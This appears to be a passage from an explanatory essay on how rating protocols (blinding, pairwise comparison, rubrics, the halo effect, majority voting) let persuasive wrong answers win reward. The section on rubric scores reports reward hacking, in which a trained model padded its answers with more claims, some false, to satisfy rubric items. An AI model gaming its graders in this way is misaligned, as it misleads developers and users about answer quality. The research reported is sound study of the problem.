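A developer can test blinding by asking raters to guess the source after they give their verdict. If they guess better than chance, the blinding has failed. Asking before the verdict, as Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues did, encourages raters to let the guess influence their verdict. A developer could also hide the source by having a model rewrite every answer in the same plain style. But the rewrite might drop a necessary qualification or fix an error, and the rater would then be judging a different answer.

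### When the source is real evidence

Sometimes a rater has good reason to trust one source more than another. Suppose one model answers 90% of medical questions correctly and another answers 60%, and a reader finds 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones plausible. An answer the reader finds plausible has a 94% chance of being correct if it came from the better model and a 71% chance if it came from the other. Someone using the answer to decide whether to take a medicine should want to know which model wrote it.

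Knowing the source is much less useful to a rater in training, because the answers usually come from a single model and the source can't show which of them are right. If the ratings are meant to compare the reliability of several models, relying on the models' reputations makes the measurement circular. In either case, hiding the source takes little useful information away from the rater.

Hiding the source does more harm when some answers come from human experts and the question is beyond the rater's expertise. Authorship may then be the best evidence available, and a rater who can't see it might prefer a fluent wrong answer to the expert's. The label experiments can't show how large this harm would be. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that such studies usually keep the real source constant. Nahar and colleagues chose labels that carried no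 information about the reasoning.

### What comparison cancels

Raters differ in how generous they are, and one person's 7 may be another's 5. Comparing answers removes this problem, but it doesn't remove persuasion. A simple model of a rater's score shows why:

score = *q* + *ℓ* + λ*p*

Here *q* is the quality of the answer, *ℓ* is the rater's leniency, *p* is the answer's persuasiveness, and λ is the weight that persuasiveness has in the rater's judgment. When one rater judges both A and B, the difference between the scores is

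(*q*_A − *q*_B) + λ(*p*_A − *p*_B).

Leniency has disappeared because it was the same for both answers. Persuasiveness remains, at full strength.

Suppose a correct but hesitant answer has quality 6 and persuasiveness 1, a wrong but confident answer has quality 4 and persuasiveness 6, and λ is 0.5. A lenient rater who adds 1 point scores them 7.5 and 8. A strict rater who takes off 2 points scores them 4.5 and 5. If the lenient rater scores only the correct answer and the strict rater only the wrong one, the correct answer wins by 2.5 points. If they swap answers, it loses by 3.5. If each rater compares both answers instead, the result no longer depends on who rated which answer, and both raters prefer the wrong one by half a point.

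In the Bradley–Terry model, raters choose A over B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). If the wrong answer leads by half a point, raters choose it 62% of the time. A reward model fitted to many such choices would learn *r* = *q* + λ*p*, up to a constant. The same formula also produces rankings, as in *HEART* (2026), which applied it to 42,000 comparisons of emotional support written by people and by 16 language models.

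The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every *r* would not change its predictions. Comparisons can therefore show which answer is better, but not whether either is good.

Developers can also remove leniency without asking raters to compare answers. They can have the same rater score both answers separately, or subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores. Like comparison, both methods leave λ*p* in place.

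### Whether comparison is more reliable in practice

Developers often assume that people agree more when they compare answers than when they score them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 annotators on a graduate computer science course. They judged 720 pairs of model answers, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, choosing between the two. Two annotators judged each pair.

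People agreed about as much when scoring answers as when comparing them. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted each person's scores into a preference, two people preferred the same answer, or both had no preference, in 54% of cases, compared with 59% for direct comparisons. If differences in leniency had been a major source of disagreement, agreement should have been clearly higher for comparisons than for raw scores.

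The same person also often gave different verdicts in the two formats. In 12% of cases, their scores favoured one answer while their direct choice favoured the other. In another 28%, they expressed a preference in one format and none in the other. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) cites a study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), that also found inconsistencies between ratings and rankings, among both people and models. Switching formats therefore changes what the reward model learns, even if agreement stays the same.

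Best–worst scaling is a more efficient kind of comparison. The rater picks the best and worst of several items, usually four, and with four items these two choices settle five of the six possible pairs. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) bases the conclusion in its title on people's judgments of how positive or negative words and phrases seem. However, nobody had optimised those phrases to win votes. Reliability means only that repeated judgments agree, so a method can be reliable even when all the raters fall for the same confident answer.

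Tripathi and colleagues tested persuasion on model judges. They took answers that a judge had initially passed over and told another model to rewrite them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. Judges that compared the answers then switched their preference in about 35% of cases. When judges scored each answer separately, the order of the scores flipped in only 9% of cases.

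Scoring may look robust here partly because it is insensitive. On pairs of equal quality, judges gave identical scores 85–93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons. Judges who rarely score two answers differently will rarely favor the wrong one, but they will also miss small real improvements. Another test suggests that insensitivity isn't the whole explanation. Tripathi and colleagues made answers that broke one, two or three formatting instructions, then made those answers more assertive. Judges who compared them with a fully compliant answer became much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two instructions, while judges who scored them separately stayed about as accurate.

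In the model above, λ appears to be larger when these judges compare answers than when they score them. A comparison draws attention to the differences between two answers, and if the answers are equally good, they differ in style. The judges were four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and much stronger models exist now. Whether people behave the same way is an open question, because the annotators in the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev rated unaltered answers.

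Comparisons can also contradict each other. If A beats B and B beats C, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will usually beat C. Tripathi and colleagues found that two other model judges failed to prefer A to C in 8% and 11% of such cases. When the judges ranked three answers at once, replacing one of them reversed the order of the other two in 7–17% of cases. Best–worst scaling may have the same weakness.

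### Answer order

A rater who compares two answers has to read one of them first, and may favour it for that reason. The Bradley–Terry model can include this as a bonus *o* for the first answer:

P(first answer preferred) = σ(r_first − r_second + *o*).

If *o* is 0.4, raters choose the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A developer who always put the new model's answer first would see an improvement where there was none. Randomising the order gives each answer the bonus half the time, so two equal answers each win 50% of comparisons. This removes the bias but adds some noise. Showing each pair in both orders takes twice as many ratings but also shows which verdicts depend on the order.

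Dsouza and Kovatchev saw little sign of an order effect in people. Annotators chose the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%, but the answers shown first had also scored higher when shown alone. Order effects can be severe in models used as judges. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their experiments for this reason, showed every pair to the remaining judges in both orders, and combined the results.

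Swapping the labels on two answers doesn't remove the need to swap their positions. In one of the experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the first of two stories 78% of the time when it was labelled "human" and the second was labelled "LLM", and 62% of the time with the labels reversed. On average it chose the first story 70% of the time, either because it favours the first position or because the first stories were better. The stories never changed places, so the results can't show which.

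Randomising the order has no effect on persuasiveness, because a convincing answer takes its advantage to either position.

### Adjusting for length and style

If a developer can measure a persuasive feature, they can try to subtract its effect. Chatbot Arena publishes rankings that adjust for the length of answers and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. The adjustment adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

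P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + β(x_A − x_B)).

Here *x* measures a feature such as length, and β is how strongly that feature predicts votes. The method estimates β and the models' scores together from the votes. The same two models are compared on many prompts, and the longer answer doesn't always come from the same one. If the longer answer tends to win whichever model wrote it, β is positive, and the models' scores exclude that advantage.

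Suppose a model beats its rival 65% of the time, which is a lead of 0.62 in log-odds. If its answers are typically longer and the extra length accounts for 0.4 of that lead, its adjusted lead is 0.22 and its adjusted win rate is 55%.

The calculation doesn't show whether voters were right to prefer the longer answers. They may have been impressed by padding, or the longer answers may have included a necessary step missing from the shorter ones. β captures both effects, so the adjustment removes credit for completeness along with credit for padding. It also leaves in the effect of any unmeasured persuasive feature, unless that feature correlates with length or formatting.

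Researchers can isolate the effect of formatting by showing raters the same content with and without it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this to find out whether model judges were biased towards markdown, the code for headings, lists and bold text. Two people, one of them the first author, each compared 30 pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time. The paper treats a model's preference as bias when human readers don't share it, and on that basis finds four of its five model judges biased. But the human preference was measured from only 60 verdicts and could easily be due to chance.

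Human preference is also the wrong standard here, because the protocol is meant to protect human raters from being swayed. A better test is whether the formatting helps raters tell better answers from worse ones. If it does, the developer should keep the credit answers get for headings, and otherwise has good reason to remove it.

### Two wrong answers

Forced comparison works worst when both answers are wrong. If they are equally bad, quality cancels out and raters choose A with probability σ(λ(*p*_A − *p*_B)). They therefore tend to choose the more persuasive answer, and training pushes the model towards it. The same happens when both answers are equally good, but then the chosen answer is correct.

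Pairs in which both answers are wrong are common on hard questions. If a model gets 30% of its answers right and the two answers are independent, 49% of pairs contain two wrong answers, 42% contain one of each, and 9% contain two correct ones. A model's errors tend to repeat, so the real share of pairs with two wrong answers is probably higher. Raters then spend about half their time on comparisons that can teach the model little except how to be convincing.

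One remedy is to let raters decline to choose, and people do use this option. Annotators in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study had no preference in 20% of cases. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters called two conversations equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. A forced choice would have turned those ties into preferences that the raters didn't hold. In the other 57 comparisons, the raters' choice matched an automatic correctness score 41 times.

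Chatbot Arena lets raters vote "both are bad" as well as "tie". If the developer counts a "both are bad" vote as a tie, training pulls the two answers' scores together, which removes the reward for being the more convincing of the two. But training then doesn't capture that both answers are bad, so they could still score higher than correct answers to other questions.

An absolute threshold fixes this. The rater says whether each answer is acceptable, and the reward model learns

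P(rater accepts A) = σ(r_A − *t*),

where *t* is the score at which raters accept half of the answers. Rejecting both answers now lowers both scores. However, strict raters reject more answers than lenient ones, so leniency is back, and the developer has to correct for it.

Neither remedy works unless raters notice that the answers are wrong. In the earlier example, raters under Protocol A accept 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and raters under Protocol B accept 75% and 25%. If they judge the two answers in a pair independently, they reject both this often:

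| The pair contains | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Two wrong answers | 16% | 56% |
| One correct and one wrong | 4% | 19% |
| Two correct answers | 1% | 6% |

Under Protocol A, raters would choose "both bad" for only about one in six of the pairs in which both answers are bad. Under Protocol B, they would choose it for more than half of those pairs, but also for 19% of the pairs in which a comparison could have rewarded the correct answer.

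A developer can combine the formats, much as GopherCite's did, by having raters accept or reject each answer and then compare only the answers they accepted. Raters then make up to three judgments per pair instead of one. This probably adds only modest work, because a rater who compares two answers already has to read both.

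## Rating one criterion at a time

When raters give an overall verdict, a confident tone can outweigh a factual error, whether they are scoring answers or comparing them. Raters can instead judge accuracy, relevance and other qualities separately, so that a well-written wrong answer gets credit only for its writing. This works if they can judge each quality independently of the others, which they often find hard.

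### One answer, rated three ways

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) contains test questions for model judges. One asks what happens if you leave your phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens. The wrong answer claims that a 2021 paper by Sokolov and colleagues documented phones dying from this.

A holistic rating is a single overall score. A rater impressed by the citation might score the wrong answer 4 out of 5. Holistic ratings also depend heavily on what each rater values. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined for their annotators, and two annotators gave the same answer the same score only 36% of the time. In about 10% of cases, their scores were at least three points apart on a five-point scale.

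In a multi-criterion rating, the rater scores several qualities separately. The same rater might give the phone answer 4 for accuracy, 5 for relevance, 5 for clarity and 3 for completeness, which averages 4.25.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often specific to one question. With yes/no rubric items, the rater only decides whether each description fits the answer. Suppose the rater looks for the Sokolov paper and can't find it:

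| Rubric item | Weight | Fits the answer? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that no particular harm results | +5 | No | 0 |
| Answers the question directly | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Names a source | +1 | Yes | 1 |
| Cites a paper that doesn't seem to exist | −2 | Yes | 0 |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for turning such verdicts into a reward:

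score = (weight of desirable items met + weight of undesirable items avoided) / total weight,

ignoring minus signs. The phone answer scores 3/10, or 0.3. Without the top item it would score 3/5, or 0.6. The rubric catches the error mainly because its author already knew the correct answer, so the expertise that the rater lacks has to come from whoever writes the rubric.

### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a general impression, or one striking quality, influences ratings of other qualities. For example, a rater who likes an answer's confident tone may also judge it more accurate. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Thorndike (1920) and quotes Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who described it as the influence of "a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". The effect can occur even when people have enough evidence to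 judge each attribute separately.

Accuracy and clarity scores can rise and fall together without a halo effect, because the qualities themselves may go together. For example, a model that understands a question tends to answer it both correctly and clearly. To detect a halo effect, researchers have to change one quality, leave another alone, and see whether the score for the unchanged one moves. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* describes a test of this kind in which a language model rates one attribute of an item, with or without a favourable or unfavourable description of an unrelated attribute.

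A simple model shows why adding criteria may not help. Let

score on criterion *k* = *q*_k + *hg*,

where *q*_k is the answer's true quality on that criterion, *g* is the rater's general impression, and *h* is how strongly the impression affects each score. Suppose *h* is 0.5, and the rater's impression is −2 for a correct but hesitant answer and +2 for a wrong but confident one.

| Criterion | Correct answer, true → scored | Wrong answer, true → scored |
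|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 → 7 | 4 → 5 |
| Completeness | 6 → 5 | 6 → 7 |
| Relevance | 6 → 5 | 6 → 7 |
| Clarity | 6 → 5 | 6 → 7 |
| Average | 6.5 → 5.5 | 5.5 → 6.5 |

The correct answer should win by one point but loses by one. Averaging reduces independent random errors, but it doesn't cancel *hg* because every score contains it. On a longer form, the correct answer loses by more. If the answers are equally good on 19 criteria and differ only in accuracy, the correct answer's true lead shrinks to 0.2 points, and it loses by 1.8.

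The accuracy score alone still favours the correct answer, 7 to 5. Separate criteria can therefore help, as long as the developer doesn't combine the scores in a way that cancels the benefit. In this example, accuracy would need more than half the total weight for the correct answer to win. The developer could also require a minimum accuracy score before counting the other criteria.

### How a confident tone hides errors

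*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well people judge criteria separately. Several language models responded to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, and another group marked which of ten kinds of error it contained.

Refusing to answer reduced the overall score most. Factual errors and errors in repeating information from the request reduced it much less. Rating factual accuracy separately therefore records errors that tend to be easy to miss in an overall score, provided that raters notice them.

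Hosking and colleagues also included some answers that the same model had written for a different request. These deserved worse marks for relevance but not for factual accuracy, since the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers. They seem to have decided an answer was bad and then found other faults in it, even though the instructions asked them to judge each kind of error separately.

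In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the answers' style. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Other instructions were to use short words suitable for a child, or the long words and technical terms of an expert. Crowdworkers looked for errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves.

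| Style | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found one | Largest possible share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The last column divides the crowdworkers' figure by the researchers'. This gives an upper limit on the share of answers with factual errors that crowdworkers caught, because some of their marks may have been false alarms. If the researchers' sample was typical, crowdworkers passed at least 43% of the cautious answers that contained factual errors, and at least 91% of the assertive ones. Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors they marked, but they underestimated the repetition in both complex and assertive answers.

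Judging by their percentages, the researchers rated only about 50 to 60 answers per style, too few to conclude that assertive answers really contained more errors. Hosking and colleagues concede that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers' figures are statistically more reliable because they come from about 300 answers per style. The crowdworkers marked less than a third as many factual errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, and nothing suggests that the assertive answers were more accurate.

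Haste may explain part of the result, because raters with little time have to rely on how an answer sounds. They could look facts up, but they earned £0.60 per pair at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which implies they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68), though better answers may simply have sounded more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. This suggests that RLHF increases assertiveness, but Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

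Newer tests of the effect, such as Tripathi and colleagues' test of assertive rewrites, mostly use model judges. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* includes pairs in which the wrong answer presents its claim as an indisputable fact. No one seems to have directly repeated the experiment with human raters and current models, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

### Separating the judgments

A developer can give each criterion to a different rater, which stops a rater from adjusting one score to match another. But every rater still reads the whole answer and forms a general impression, so *hg* remains in each score. It also takes five raters to answer five questions that one rater could answer alone. Limiting what each rater sees would probably help more, because someone who checks a single claim against a source, without the surrounding answer, is less exposed to its tone.

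Asking about facts before asking for an overall impression adds almost no work, and WebGPT and GopherCite both used this order. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, overall scores tracked errors more closely when raters had looked for errors first than when they gave only an overall score. Checking for errors first therefore influenced the overall scores, but this doesn't show that it made them more accurate. If an assertive tone causes a rater to miss an error, that error can't lower the overall score.

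In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had raters mark the exact words that contained an error. Raters saw a question, passages from Wikipedia, a model's answer and a human-written reference answer. They marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and then looked for false or unverifiable claims in the rest. They also noted missing information and corrected the answer. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback.

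| What raters looked for | Unit | Agreement between raters | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence | 83% | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable claims | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% |

Raters seldom agreed on exactly which words to mark, so the table shows agreement about whether the unit contained an error. The percentages include agreement by chance. Raters called 75% of answers incomplete, and two people who each chose 75% of answers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. The observed agreement of 85% is therefore 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

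The same raters also compared answers overall, but agreed less. A reward model trained on these preferences predicted only 57.2% of them correctly, when guessing would get 50%. The reward model for missing information also chose between pairs of answers, and got 70.9% right. But software had constructed those pairs from the raters' corrections, which may have made them easier to predict, so the difference may not come only from asking a narrower question.

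Marking exact words should make it harder to penalise an answer out of general dislike, because the rater has to point to a specific fault. It does less to counter the effect of a confident tone, since a rater who overlooks an error has nothing to mark. Wu and colleagues didn't vary the tone, so their results can't show how much of the halo effect remained.

Human raters found fewer factual errors in answers from a model trained on the separate rewards than in answers from one trained on overall preferences. When raters compared the overall quality of answers to 200 questions, they preferred the first model's answer 30.5% of the time and the second's 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. That gap is small enough to be due to chance.

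### Asking about specific rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a dialogue system that succeeded *GopherCite* at DeepMind. The rules included not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. A rater received one rule, tried to make the model break it in conversation, and then said whether it had.

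Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules helped by having two raters independently judge each of 1,078 conversations against the specific harm rules and a general rule against harmful statements. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.37 for the general rule and 0.53 when the answers about specific rules were combined into one verdict on whether the model had broken any of them. Two raters can agree on the combined verdict even if they objected to different things.

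Classifiers that received specific rules also performed better. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a classifier that received the rules ranked the pair correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for one trained on a single label for harm. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. The researchers also trained the two classifiers differently, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. Both results measure consistency with human verdicts, which can be wrong.

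A halo effect can have little influence on ratings for many of these rules. A rater can see whether a model claims to have feelings without deciding how good its answer is. It is much harder to see whether a claim is true, so rating one criterion at a time may help less when the criterion is accuracy.

Expert-written rubrics are meant to help raters answer such questions. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and a language model typically checks answers against them.

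Even an expert-written rubric item can be ambiguous. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three leading models with human experts on rubric items in medicine and science. The models scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, where 100 means perfect agreement. Human experts agree with each other about as well on HealthBench and a similar benchmark.

### What models learn from rubric scores

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on rubric scores for medical and science questions. One language model graded the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged them separately. All the graders in these results were models.

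With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, rubric scores rose sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at medical items that the training grader had newly marked as met. All three panel models rejected 39% of these items by weight early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

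In about 36% of these mistakes, the grader gave credit for an item with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, it gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. Hurried people could easily make the same mistakes. A rubric writer can prevent some of them by putting only one requirement in each item.

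Better grading didn't solve the other problem, which was the rubric itself. After medical training with the stronger grader, the panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, its ratings changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
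| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. Items that checked whether certain facts, disclaimers or formatting were present had 90.2% of the weight, while items that required the grader to verify a claim or confirm that something was absent had 8.6%. As training went on, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. A new claim could satisfy an item if it was right and was usually not penalized if it was wrong.

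This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once. The panel could also share biases with the training graders. But the explanation doesn't depend on who grades, because human raters who applied the same rubric faithfully would also reward the longer answers.

Wu and colleagues trained three reward models on human marks and saw a similar effect when they left one out. Without the relevance reward model, answers became 76% longer and copied large parts of the passages. Without the factual reward model, the language model answered directly but invented much more. The share of sentences without a factual error fell from 83% to 64%, by the omitted reward model's estimate. If a rubric omits a quality, a model can sacrifice it to score better on the others.

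### Choosing weights and finding omissions

Weights determine how much of one quality is worth giving up for another, and a final score doesn't show that choice. When Wu and colleagues lowered only the weight on relevance, from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became 46% longer. The share of sentences that the reward model classified as factually sound rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of text it classified as relevant fell from 64% to 42.5%. Neither setting is right for everyone, since a doctor may want the fuller answer and a patient the shorter one, but the developer chooses the weights for both.

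An average can also hide rare but serious failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than average performance, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies. If a wrong answer could kill someone, the developer shouldn't let good formatting make up for it, however the criteria are weighted.

More balanced rubrics would help, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. Even on HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight rewards things an answer includes, and 22.5% concerns errors or things to avoid. Glaese and colleagues found that a general question can reveal harms that specific questions miss. Of 566 conversations in which people tried to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 contained harms that no specific rule covered. A developer could use overall ratings to find missing criteria but keep those ratings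 out of the reward, where they could favor persuasive answers.

Several researchers address the problem through model training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a model judge to see when a model in training begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps varying. This may prevent the model from exploiting particular criteria, but it can't add ones the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts.

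Adding criteria also tires raters. For this reason, when Glaese and colleagues had conversations judged again, they limited each rater to five rules per conversation. In the study by Wu and colleagues, detailed marking took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, the same as collecting overall preferences. But raters marked and corrected only one answer in that time, instead of comparing four. Answers averaged only about 100 words, so marking a long report this way could take hours.

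## Using several independent raters

A rater who trusts a confident tone may let it influence their judgment on every criterion. Another rater might not, so a developer can have several people judge the same answer and take the majority verdict. This corrects mistakes that differ from person to person. But if an answer misleads most people in the same way, a majority vote accepts it more often than a single rater would.

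### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states it in modern form. A group votes on a question with one correct and one incorrect answer. The theorem has two premises:

- Independence: knowing whether one voter is right tells you nothing about whether another is.
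- Competence: every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than ½.

If both hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. For an odd number of voters *n*, the majority's accuracy is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* voters are right. If five raters are each right 70% of the time, all five are right on 16.8% of items, exactly four on 36.0% and exactly three on 30.9%. The majority is therefore right on 83.7% of items.

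When independent raters are each right less than half the time, majority voting lowers accuracy. If five such raters are each right 30% of the time, the majority is right only 16.3% of the time.

Real panels tend to gain less than the theorem predicts. In the study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. If the theorem's premises had held, a majority vote of even three raters with that accuracy would have been right 84.5% of the time.

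### How a persuasive error survives a vote

*Jury Theorems* warns against assuming that votes are independent just because voters can't influence each other. Common causes such as shared evidence, shared methods, and even noise or heat in the room can still make their votes agree. For raters, the answer they all read is one such cause, even if they never meet. If one rater makes a mistake, the answer is more likely to be misleading, so the next rater is more likely to make the same mistake.

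Suppose 20% of items are wrong answers with a persuasive error, and each rater judges only 20% of these correctly. Each rater judges 82.5% of the remaining items correctly, so average accuracy is 70%. The table compares these raters with raters who have a 70% chance of being right on every item.

| Number of raters | Majority accuracy, same chance on every item | Majority accuracy, with persuasive items | False acceptance on persuasive items |
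|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 80% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.6% | 90% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 77.9% | 94% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.8% | 99% |

When the set includes persuasive items, using five raters instead of one raises accuracy by about 8 points, rather than about 14. The whole gain comes from the ordinary items, where the majority is right 96% of the time. On the persuasive items, voting removes most of the accuracy that a single rater still had. Adding more raters pushes overall accuracy towards 80%, because the majority ends up right about nearly every ordinary item and wrong about nearly every persuasive one.

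A persuasive error therefore prevents the premises of independence and competence from both being true. Across all items, the raters are competent but their errors are correlated. Among the persuasive items alone, their errors are independent, but each rater is right only 20% of the time. *Jury Theorems* calls this the "fundamental tension between independence and competence": the more precisely we describe the circumstances that voters share, the more plausible independence becomes, but most people will be wrong in some of those circumstances.

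Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved a version of the theorem for this situation. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence isn't misleading, which is 80% in the example.

Human raters are sometimes right less than half the time on particular material. In the question-answering experiments by Wen and colleagues, raters accepted 65–70% of the trained model's wrong answers. If those answers had all been equally convincing and raters had judged them independently, a majority of five would have accepted 77–84%. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that, of the 13 human debate judges who decided one story mainly on who had the opportunity instead of on physical evidence, only 2 reached the right verdict. The group is tiny, and the researchers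 singled it out after seeing the results, but it illustrates how people who reason the same way can make the same mistake.

### How much an extra rater adds

Statisticians often describe correlated raters by an effective number. Let ρ be the correlation between one rater being right and another being right. The average of *n* such raters' results then varies by chance as much as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

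independent ones. If ρ is 0, the effective number is *n*. If ρ is 1, it is 1, because every rater after the first repeats what the developer already knows.

In the example with persuasive items, ρ is about 0.30, so five raters are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to 3.3. Adding more raters can never raise the equivalent number above 1/ρ, which is about 3.4.

This is a useful warning against paying for large panels, but it doesn't show whether the majority is right. Suppose 60% of items are hard but not misleading, and raters are right 52% of the time on those and 97% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is again 70%. Here ρ is 0.23, so five raters have an effective number of 2.6, slightly higher than before. Yet their majority is right only 72% of the time, compared with 78% in the persuasive example. With thousands of raters, the majority is more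 accurate here than in the persuasive example, because it approaches 100% accuracy on the hard items, while the persuasive items limit overall accuracy to 80%.

The formula uses a single correlation, so it can't distinguish items that leave raters guessing from items that lead them to the same wrong verdict. A developer needs to know the correct verdict for at least some items to tell the two kinds apart.

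### Thresholds and weights

A developer doesn't have to accept an answer whenever most raters do. In the earlier example, raters under Protocol A accept 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. They are right more often than not if most answers are correct, but on the wrong answers each rater is usually mistaken. If five of them vote independently, the result depends heavily on how many votes an answer needs:

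| Votes needed to accept | True acceptance, *a* | False acceptance, *f* | Discrimination, *a* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 90.0% | 60.0% | 0.30 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 68.3% | 0.31 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| All 5 | 59.0% | 7.8% | 0.51 |

A simple majority of five raters requires five times as many ratings as a single rater and accepts more wrong answers. Compared with a single rater, requiring four of the five votes almost halves the share of wrong answers accepted without reducing the share of correct answers accepted. These figures assume every wrong answer is equally convincing. If an answer has a persuasive error that each rater accepts 80% of the time, at least four of the five raters will accept it 74% of the time, and all five will accept it 33% of the time.

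Developers can also give some raters' votes more weight. If raters' errors are independent and a rater is right with probability *p* on both correct and wrong answers, the best weight is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. One 90% rater therefore outvotes two 70% raters but not three.

Usually the developer doesn't know how accurate each rater is. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate this without knowing the correct answers. The method starts with a rough guess at the right verdicts, such as the majority verdicts. It then estimates each rater's error rates by comparing the rater's verdicts with that guess, uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results stop changing. It works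 well when some raters are careless, because careless raters disagree with everyone else in no consistent way.

The method assumes that raters' errors are independent of one another, given the correct verdict on an item. Shared errors violate this assumption, and the method can then reward the raters who make them.

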